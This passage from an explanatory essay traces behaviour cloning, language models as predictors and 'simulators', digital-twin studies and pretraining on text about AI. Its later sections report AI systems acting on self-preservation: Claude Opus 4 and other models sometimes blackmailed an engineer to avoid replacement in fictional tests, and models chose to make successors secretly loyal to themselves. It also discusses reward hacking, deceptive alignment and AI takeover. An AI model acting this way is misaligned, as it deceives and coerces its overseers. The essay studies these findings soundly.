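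The objection weakens the first half of the simple argument more than the second. Someone who wanted to rule everyone would usually still want other people to exist, including friends and family. Suppose 10% of people would take total control if they could, and 1% of those would then allow extinction. If imitators of ten different people each got the chance, the probability that at least one would take control would be 65%, but the risk of extinction would stay below 1%. These figures are invented, but they show how a system could be "existentially safe" in Cohen and Hutter's sense and still be likely to produce a dictator.

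How the imitator gains power also matters. To seize power, it would first have to do many things that people rarely do, and an accurate copy would probably stop early on. But people might hand power over by running millions of fast copies and letting them manage banks, power grids and armies. The imitator would then be in a position that no demonstrator has ever been in, without having done anything unusual. Its training data would offer little guidance on what to do next, because the people in the data never had enough power to reveal their limits.

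### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Michael Cohen, propose an AI that makes predictions without imitating humans. They think that training on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, that these drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, and that reward training makes the problem worse.

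This is compatible with what Cohen wrote with Hutter. They compared pure imitators with reward-trained agents and considered only the risk of extinction, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with a wider range of harms and with systems that exceed human ability.

Their design first changes the training data. If an economist has written that rent control reduces the supply of housing, the data records that this economist made the claim, with the source and the date. The data omits this attribution only for things like measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. When the model explains why the economist made the claim, it must consider the possibility that the claim is true. Users can then ask how likely it is that rent control reduces the supply of housing, instead of asking what an economist would say. The model also treats a character's plea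 not to be switched off as evidence about the writer or the character, and isn't trained to continue it.

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because its training score doesn't depend on what happens after someone uses its predictions. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers must not use those results to choose between versions of the model. Ordinary pretraining on recorded text already comes close to meeting this condition. The predictor differs from a base model mainly in what it learns to predict.

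They also give a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

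They apply the same argument to inner optimizers, which would also have to produce this rare pattern of errors. Someone worried about deceptive alignment could answer that a single agent with a single goal would produce all the errors at once, so training might find the pattern much more easily than a count of possible errors suggests. In that case C could be very large. A similar question was central to the dispute over the universal prior, where a short program might also produce a long and carefully coordinated deception.

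Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for rewriting the training data but not a finished method. Their safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Anyone with a predictor that accurately predicts what a given person would do next could build an imitator by having a computer carry out each prediction. The design includes a check that withholds an output if the predictor's estimate of the resulting harm is too high, but the imitator's builder could leave the check out.

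## Why "Simulators" set GPT apart from behavior cloning

GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is also a predictor that people can run as an imitator. In September 2022, a pseudonymous researcher called janus, who had used GPT-3 to generate texts of up to hundreds of pages, published "Simulators", an essay about what kind of thing GPT is. The essay is mainly about base models.

janus first tries the categories that safety researchers already had. GPT isn't much like an agent, because it continues a villain's speech as readily as a hero's. It isn't an oracle either, since log loss rewards it for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. Nobody trained it for one job, as one would build a tool, and it obeys an instruction, as a genie would, only if obedience is a likely way for the text to continue. The last candidate is behavior cloning, which janus equates with Christiano's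 mimicry. Here the objection is milder. janus agrees that GPT is a behavior clone but thinks the phrase leads people to expect the wrong things.

### Four wrong expectations

The phrase "behavior cloning" suggests a single demonstrator. Bratko's pole-balancing controllers came from one student's recordings, and Christiano's copycat copies its own user. GPT learned from a large part of the internet, including text that no one person wrote, such as a quarrel on a forum. Its imitation is therefore much less reassuring than that of a system that does only what one decent person would do, because GPT may do anything that somebody, somewhere, would do.

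janus also finds it inadequate to call GPT "parameterized" behavior cloning, in which the model has learned many agents and the prompt selects one, because most prompts that lead to coherent text never occur in the training data. Language lets people combine familiar parts into new meanings. If a prompt names one of 1,000 occupations, one of 1,000 places and one of 1,000 problems, there are a billion possible scenes, such as a beekeeper in a lighthouse who has lost the key to a safe. A model that has learned the 3,000 parts and how they fit together can continue any of these scenes, even though nobody has demonstrated most of them.

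Each token the program draws also becomes part of the prompt, so if the prompt selects an agent, it selects one again after each token. For example, if a doctor's letter breaks off because a child grabs the pen, the words that follow are likely to be a child's. In janus's description, each "agent" chooses its successor, and neither has to come from the training data.

Finally, janus argues that a predictor can learn more from a set of records than how to match the best performance in it, because the records together also show which conditions lead to which results. This contradicts the common expectation that a copy will be no better than the original.

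"Simulators" concludes that GPT clones the behavior of a universe rather than of one person. GPT learns a rule for how situations develop, which also applies to situations that never occurred. Similarly, astronomers worked out the law of gravity from the motions of a few bodies, and the same law gives the orbit of any hypothetical planet.

### The rule and the characters

The comparison with physics also underlies the distinction between a simulator and a simulacrum. GPT corresponds to the laws of physics, and a simulacrum corresponds to something that moves according to them. A student who fails an algebra exam obeys the same laws of physics as one who passes, so the failure doesn't show that the laws rule out passing. Yet people would conclude from a poor answer to a single prompt that GPT-3 couldn't do a task. janus cites tests in which merely reordering the examples in the prompt raised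 accuracy by up to 30%.

A simulacrum doesn't have to be a person or have a goal. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) contrasts a description of a quiet forest with a speech urging people to recycle. The same model can write both, but only the speech has a speaker with a goal.

Suppose a prompt contains a data sheet that lists a pump's minimum operating temperature as 5 °C, followed by an email in which a client asks the sales representative whether the pump can stay outdoors all winter. The same model continues this prompt twice. In the first continuation, the representative says that the pump needs a heated room, and the client orders a different one. In the second, the representative promises that the pump will be fine, and the text then skips to January, when the client writes that the casing has cracked and demands a refund.

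The two continuations seem to support opposite answers to the question of whether GPT is honest. Distinguishing the simulator from its simulacra replaces that question with two better ones. The first is whether the representative lies, which is about a simulacrum and has a different answer in each text. The second is how often this prompt leads to a lying representative, which is about the simulator, and one could answer it by running the prompt a thousand times.

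The term "behavior cloning" describes only the lie in the second text, since a clone of the representative would also lie at some rate. The same model also produced the client who exposes the lie and the frost that cracks the pump, and it serves neither character's interests.

janus calls the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a hero in a story, whose enemies make the text more predictable and the hero's life worse. Training gives a base model no direct reason to help its characters or to steer toward easy text, because it never generates text during training. The thesis assumes that training succeeded and didn't produce an inner optimizer. It also doesn't make the characters safe if their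 emails reach real people.

GPT differs from physics in where the knowledge is located. A student's knowledge of algebra is in the student, not in the laws of physics, whereas most of the knowledge in GPT is in the rule. For example, the pump prompt doesn't mention that water expands when it freezes, so the model has to supply that fact. janus acknowledges that rules and configurations play different roles in the two cases. We can therefore ask what knowledge GPT contains apart from what any character shows, though the same question makes no sense for the laws of physics.

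### What a mixture of sources already explains

Janus's first reason is partly about the history of cloning, and the practice had already begun to change. Three months before the essay, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) presented Behavior Transformer, a cloning method for large collections of human demonstrations, which they described as varied and having several modes. It sorts actions into groups and then adds a correction, so it can learn two different habits without averaging them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda define a demonstrator still more broadly, allowing any policy, including one that picks an author at random and then writes as that author would.

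The third reason, that the prompt keeps changing, is also weaker than it looks. If all text came from a fixed set of sources, the ideal predictor would use

P(next token | text) = Σ P(source i | text) × Pᵢ(next token | text)

where Pᵢ gives the habits of source i. Suppose a letter about a flat comes from a landlord with probability 0.6 and from a tenant with probability 0.4. The next words are that the boiler "is broken again", which a tenant would write half the time at this point and a landlord 5% of the time. The probability of a tenant rises to

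0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.87

The apparent writer has changed, but the sources and the rule for weighing them are the same. What looks like one agent choosing the next can therefore be ordinary updating within a fixed mixture.

The example does show a difference from Cohen's imitator, which never treats its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. When a program feeds a base model's output back to it, the model treats that output as evidence about the writer. Even if the program drew "is broken again" by chance, the model continues as though a tenant had probably written the letter. Similarly, one unlucky draw can lead the model to write the sales representative as a habitual liar.

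Prompts that never occur in the data are harder to explain with the mixture. The formula still gives an answer for the beekeeper in the lighthouse, because a policy assigns probabilities after every possible history. But that answer depends on Pᵢ, and the data contain no source in that situation, so the model has to put together a plausible one from parts. One could still call this a clone that generalizes well, as a driving clone must when it sees a new street. "Simulator" is the more useful word here because, unlike "clone", it draws attention to the combining.

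Even when the true source is in the data, a model usually can't identify it. The *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* connects this with janus's other main idea, that language models are "multiverse generators". The same opening may lead to the landlord's letter in one run and the tenant's in the next.

Readers disagreed about how much the new vocabulary adds. One skeptic thought it added little to saying that the model predicts what would come next in its training data, and advised people to look closely at that data. A defender answered that the vocabulary corrects the mistakes of treating GPT as an agent with a goal and of dismissing it as a parrot that understands nothing. janus later said that most of the essay was obvious and that its contribution was to point things out and supply words for them.

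### The Decision Transformer

To show that a predictor can outdo its demonstrators, janus used the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that turns reinforcement learning into prediction. Its developers label each step of a recorded run with the total reward still to come, then train a transformer to predict the next action from this label and the run so far. To use the system, they set the label to a high reward and carry out the actions the transformer predicts.

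On a small map, for example, a wanderer goes from the start to X or Y with equal probability. From X, it goes to the goal or back to the start, again with equal probability, and from Y it can only go back to the start. A quarter of random walks reach the goal in two steps, all of them through X. A predictor that has learned from these walks, and is given a label indicating that two steps remain, therefore goes to X and then to the goal every time. It is four times as likely to take the shortest route as the wanderers it learned from.

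janus wrote that the Decision Transformer could match the best offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings, "despite being trained on random trajectories". A comment on the essay corrected this. The original experiments had used random data only for a toy problem much like the map. The commenter belonged to a team that had tried harder tasks. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tested the Decision Transformer and other methods on three simulated robots that run or hop. In their results, 0 is the score of random behavior and 100 is an expert's.

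| Method | Random data | Mixed medium and expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 2.9 | 71.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% of runs | 2.6 | 104.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 3.9 | 100.8 |
| CQL, which learns the value of actions | 10.1 | 99.1 |

With random data, the Decision Transformer scored only about 4% of what it did with the mixed data, barely more than a plain clone. CQL, a standard reinforcement learning method, did better but still scored only 10. Part of the reason is that random actions rarely complete a long task. On the map, a quarter of all walks take two correct steps in a row. But if a task needs the right choice between two actions 50 times in a row, only about one random run in 10¹⁵ will succeed, so the recordings contain no successful run to learn from.

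With the mixed data, the Decision Transformer did much better than a plain clone but no better than a clone of the best runs. Emmons and colleagues studied a simpler imitator with the same kind of label, trained on data from one medium walker and one expert. When they asked it for a score of 100, it got about 70, and when they asked for 110, it got about 105, but it couldn't produce scores in between. The label seemed only to determine which of the two walkers it copied. Janus had found this kind of parameterized cloning inadequate.

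The principle behind janus's fourth reason holds up better than the example. Emmons and colleagues also trained imitators on random data labeled with goals, such as a position to reach. A random run that ends up somewhere is a valid demonstration of how to get there, so the data contained plenty of accidental successes. The imitator reached its goal in 96% of trials on a door task and 82% on an object-pushing task, but only 15% on a task where a robotic claw had to turn a valve.

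Goals also helped in a maze where the recordings were poor and doing well required combining pieces of different runs. The plain clone scored 0 out of 100, and the imitator with a goal scored 58. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, might lead one to expect a worse result, since it warns that predicting sequences may not be enough when success requires combining fragments. How far a predictor can surpass its demonstrators therefore depends on what their records contain and what one asks for.

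### "Predictors, not imitators"

In 2023, Yudkowsky rejected both names in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was arguing against the belief that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but the model has to predict the factors from 8,633. If the primes have 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known system can recover them from the product. Predicting the list is therefore much harder than writing it.

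Log loss keeps rewarding a model for improving far beyond the writer's ability. Suppose a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. A model that can't factor the product has to guess the first prime almost digit by digit, with a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or nearly 700 nats in total. A model that could factor it would be unsure only which prime comes first, with a loss of 0.69 nats.

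Yudkowsky adds that people may spend days writing a text that the model must predict on the fly, and that news stories report events nobody could have foreseen. The model must also predict which mistakes people will make. He compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play all their errors without being prone to them herself. Because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

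The primes example also shows how calling GPT a "simulator" can overstate what it does. Bereska and Gavves state a "simulator hypothesis" that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that caused it. But the list-maker multiplied primes to get the product, and repeating that process doesn't help a model that has the product and needs the primes. One critic of janus's essay objected that GPT solves many problems that this kind of simulation can't. A defender replied that janus makes a weaker claim, that the text itself is the simulated world and GPT supplies the rule for its next state. On that reading, the network can calculate the next token by any method.

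Another commenter suggested using "predictor" for the network alone and "simulator" for the network together with the loop that draws tokens and feeds them back. janus agreed. This settles the argument about names, but does not explain how the network arrives at its predictions.

Christiano accepted that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and could in principle become far more capable than people, but he pointed out that the training loss alone doesn't show where its ability comes from. A model might be clever in order to predict what people write, or it might get much of its cleverness by copying the steps people write down. One test is to have it predict the outcome of a news story directly, then have it predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning. Christiano thought each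 method was better in some ways, but that imitating human steps seemed more useful for most economically important work.

He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about a model that is far from perfect. He imagined rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the time without any skill, by choosing moves at random.

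Another critic argued that human brains also work by predicting, in their case sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison. The critic argued that the important thing is how a system with limited resources reduces its errors. Copying the process that causes someone's systematic mistakes is often the way to predict them that uses the fewest resources, and truly random mistakes aren't worth trying to predict. This is a reason to expect some humanlike thinking in a predictor, contrary to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

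Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to show that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human abilities. The critic agreed with that claim but not with the argument for it. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly noted that its examples show that the training task is prediction, whereas its title is about what the trained models are. The reviewer also considered the limits of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024", because developers were by then adding synthetic data and reward training.

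In the same dispute, one commenter expected a GPT trained on human chess games to play like a human and lose badly to a dedicated chess program. Another replied that texts often give the result before the events. If the game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play better than any human. The stated result plays the same role as the Decision Transformer's label. The walker experiment gives a reason for caution, since an imitator asked to play better than anyone in its data may simply copy the best player there.

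### When the source is out of reach

In Christiano's example, a robot that couldn't stack blocks as fast as a person scored best by knocking them over, as the person sometimes did. A base model that can't match its source does almost the opposite.

Suppose that people given a certain kind of math problem write a correct proof 95% of the time and write that they give up the other 5%. A model can't find the proofs, but it can easily learn how often people begin each way. Log loss is lowest if the model starts a proof 95% of the time, when its average loss on that first choice is 0.20 nats. If it gave up 99.9% of the time, that loss would be about 6.6 nats. In training, the model must then predict each line of the person's actual proof, whichever opening it had rated more likely. Starting a proof less often wouldn't make those lines any easier to predict.

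When GPT generates text, it attempts proofs as often as people do and fills them with steps that look likely. If it can't factor a product of 300-digit primes, it writes digits that look like a factor. An adversarially trained image generator can hide hands to avoid drawing them badly, but GPT gains nothing in training by avoiding hard problems.

The promise of imitation fails here too. The people in the example either proved the result or gave up, so none of them wrote a false proof. Log loss penalizes the model for giving the right proof too little probability, but it doesn't distinguish between an obviously wrong proof and one that would fool an expert.

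## What trained models show about copying people

Christiano's copycat was supposed to do what its user would do. To make a language model act as a particular person, researchers usually describe that person in the prompt and have the model answer as them. The result is often called a digital twin.

### One particular person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and work, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later to measure how much their own answers changed, since that limits how closely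 even a perfect copy could match them.

The 2024 version of the study became known for its 85% figure, which is the share of survey answers the twins got right divided by the share that participants repeated two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and added baselines.

| Source of the predicted answer | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
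| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins now score 92% by the 2024 measure. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% without any information about anyone, so it is more informative to measure from that baseline. The best twins close about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and twins built from demographic details close about a twentieth.

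The twins did worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins that had only demographic details and 0.28 for a prediction of the average choice. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The games involve decisions with money at stake, so they are closer than the survey to what an agent would do for its user.

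*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on questions less closely related to what the model had been told. It drew on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions. Of these people, 1,784 took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant.

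| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people. If the answers followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.197 would mean that the twins' answers rank two random people correctly about 56% of the time. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

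The accuracy can be high while the correlation is low because predicting the average answer is often close enough to score well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate a proposed tax at 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it at 80. Predicting 60 for everyone would still be 80% accurate for that person. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's deviations. The plain average did better than the models in all four, even though it used nothing about the person. It did have the advantage of using other participants' answers to the same question.

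Some of what the models miss is noise that nobody could predict. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much by using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, and most of that was specific to the question. For example, someone who favors most public spending may consistently oppose a new stadium. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

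Training the models further on human answers didn't help. In Peng's data, the extra training raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the answers looked more like those of a real crowd. But the question-specific part that the twins recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation.

Park's twins probably did better because more of the information they were given was relevant to the questions. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Similarly, Ahn's models captured 13.4% of the variation in which policies a person supports, but only 0.4% on questions outside that task. A twin seems to copy the person where the record is relevant and otherwise to answer as people in general would.

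### What a group can hide

Predictions for groups are more accurate. A system described in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. On unseen questions, its predicted distribution of answers had a total variation distance of 0.045 from the real one, meaning about 4.5% of the answers would have to change for the two to match. Using the national figure for every group gave a distance of 0.056, so here too much of the accuracy came from the overall average.

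Predictions can match the distribution of a group's responses without being accurate for individuals. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a set of predictions among the participants could assign every prediction to the wrong person while leaving the distribution unchanged. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore treats a twin's usefulness as something to establish separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate.

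These results are an imperfect test of imitation, because most of the twins are chat assistants playing a part, and developers trained those assistants first to predict text and then to be helpful. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites results from a benchmark called Psych-201, in which the later training made models from several families match human behavior less well. Peng's twins also had knowledge that their humans lacked. A base model with the same records might be a better copy. But when Peng and colleagues tried Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, it did worse than GPT-4.1, though perhaps only because it was built on a weaker model.

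If an agent meant to do what its user would do falls back on the average person, the effect depends on the decision. Nearly everyone would refuse to empty a colleague's bank account, so the agent would refuse too. The copycat is therefore most reliable at avoiding the grave harms it was designed to prevent. It is much less reliable for decisions on which decent people differ, such as whether to forgive a late payment or turn down a job in another city. The agent may then do what most people would do and present it as the user's choice. Peng's twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, so some users would get a worse copy than others.

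What users say about themselves can mislead the agent as well. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people play a six-round game with each of five AI partners. In every round, players could talk with the partner before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted the choices. The dialogue improved their predictions when players did what they had said they would do, and worsened them when players broke their word. Players also cooperated more with an agreeable partner than with an extraverted one, but the predictions hardly changed from one partner to another.

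Even an agent with accurate probabilities can misrepresent its user by always taking the most likely action. If someone orders fish 60% of the time and pasta 40%, the agent orders fish every time. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) suggests that personalized agents could therefore narrow people's choices more than generic agents do.

### Playing better than the players

Always taking the most likely action can also make an imitator better than anyone it learned from. A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1, a program draws each action with the probability the model gives it. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favors the more likely actions. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely action.

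Suppose a model learns from three chess players who each blunder in a different position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunder | Best move | Best move |
| Ben | Best move | Blunder | Best move |
| Carl | Best move | Best move | Blunder |

A perfect imitator of this group gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at temperature 1 it plays that move as often as each player does. At temperature 0.5, it plays the best move 80% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the temperature nears 0. A low temperature works like a majority vote, in which the other players outvote anyone who blunders.

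Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tried this with real games. They took about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and trained small transformers to predict the text of the moves. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training text did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

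At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1500, well above every player they had learned from. They did not do this at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its experts if each expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. The gain at low temperature came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

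The third model didn't surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. Random errors by the weaker player can explain the gap between ratings of 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up often, the 1500 group's moves were less varied than those of the weaker groups. A simpler explanation may be that such a small model playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from.

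A majority vote makes shared mistakes more frequent. If Ana and Ben both fall for the same trap and Carl doesn't, a model imitating the three of them falls for it two-thirds of the time at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0. Similarly, if sales representatives lie in one reply out of 200, and lying is never the likeliest reply, an imitator at a very low temperature never lies. But if 60% of them would deny that a late delivery was the company's fault, the imitator denies it to every client. Each denial adds ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, to its divergence from the people it copies. After twenty such decisions the total is about 10 nats, the smaller of the two budgets in the experiment with the silent teacher.

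### Other ways past the demonstrators

Averaging out errors only produces moves that someone in the data would have played, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence of new reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route denoising and add two others, selection and generalization. To test these routes, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on what the experts wrote.

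Denoising worked even when each expert was usually wrong. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the same correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

Selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 95% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates both is right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, even at temperature 1. If both write equally about the two subjects, it is right only half the time. In the experiments, the model became highly accurate even when each expert knew as little as 1% or 10% of the facts, as long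 as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own areas.

Generalization goes further, because the model combines facts known to different experts. If one expert writes that a chemist works at a certain institute and another writes that the institute is in Oslo, neither could say which city the chemist works in. A model could work it out if it has learned a general way to join two facts instead of memorizing each answer. Abreu and colleagues argue that training favors the general method when it is simpler than memorizing. All three routes need sources that differ, so an imitator of one person has much less room to improve than an imitator of the whole internet.

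This matters for safety arguments that depend on the demonstrators' limits. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Branwen's story argument relied on what a novelist doesn't know, but a model that has also learned from security engineers and biologists might supply the missing knowledge. These experiments show that a model can exceed each of the people it copies, without amplification or a reward. They don't show how far that could go, since joining two invented facts is a much smaller step than planning a takeover.

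### Imitating what people wrote about AI

The early proposals assumed that somebody would choose a trustworthy person to copy. Language models learn from web text, which includes the words of liars and fictional villains. It also includes a great deal of writing about AI systems, much of it about systems that turn against people. When a prompt describes a model as an AI assistant, this writing is some of the most relevant text the model has learned from.

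Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured the effect of such text by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus machine-written stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. For one of these models, the added text showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and for the other, it showed them behaving well.

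The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one, the model could design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in the table's first group of questions, but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
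|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence on bad examples is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose badly 50% of the time, so the first and third models were close to guessing on the covered situations. On the situations that weren't covered, the extra bad examples made no difference. Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the rate of bad choices to 31% and 22%, which is the clearest sign that such writing does harm. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the added documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and deciding against it, while the model with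 the filtered data had hardly read about such decisions.

All four models then got the same further training as chat assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the simple view that models become whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early may make it easier for later training to target.

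These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, with one training run for each condition and no reinforcement learning. Anthropic has studied the same effect in a production model that could take actions. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic believed this behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

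That statement is based on *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests it worked on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in that story would do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

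Stories about good AIs might have reduced blackmail whatever its cause, so the reduction doesn't establish what the cause was. Tice's filtered model is more direct evidence that writing about AI contributes to bad choices, though only on written questions. Together, the two studies make it likely that this writing is part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part.

Another of Kutasov's results is directly relevant to behavior cloning. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. This reduced bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Bratko had suspected a similar gap in his pole-balancing work, where the recordings used to train the clones left out the operators' goals.

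### Writing the demonstrator into the data

If the training data contains nobody suitable to imitate, developers can try to add someone. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents in a training set. Each comment judged the preceding text against a written constitution, and a marker showed that the assistant was writing. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on this text, then trained them to chat in the same voice. This is closer to the trusted demonstrator of the early proposals than ordinary web text is, but the demonstrator is a character that another model wrote.

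Including the comments from the start of training, rather than only at the end, lowered the larger model's rate of risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points. The difference was about 4 points for a smaller model with less training. Tice and colleagues had found that timing mattered less. Their models made bad choices 15.2% of the time after chat training when such documents were added in the last 1% of base training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

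The difference in training material may explain the disagreement. Tice's documents described AI systems in situations much like the test questions, which a model can perhaps learn late. Minder's comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply the values behind them to new dilemmas. But adding the comments at the end was enough in Minder's study too for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because Tice's models were larger.

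The model also has to learn to answer users as the character. Most of the benefit on the moral dilemmas disappeared when the chat training used ordinary responses instead of ones in the character's voice. Further training on chemistry texts also weakened the benefit, though the models trained on the comments from the start kept their lead.

Reward training is a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training rewarded harmless behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked at training that rewards cheating. Models that learn to cheat for a reward can become misaligned in unrelated ways, possibly because they associate cheating with being bad in general. Jose and Stastny tried to break this link beforehand with documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The models then described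 cheating favorably, but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. Telling the models during reward training that cheating was acceptable prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that added documents can create new associations fairly predictably but do not easily override existing ones.
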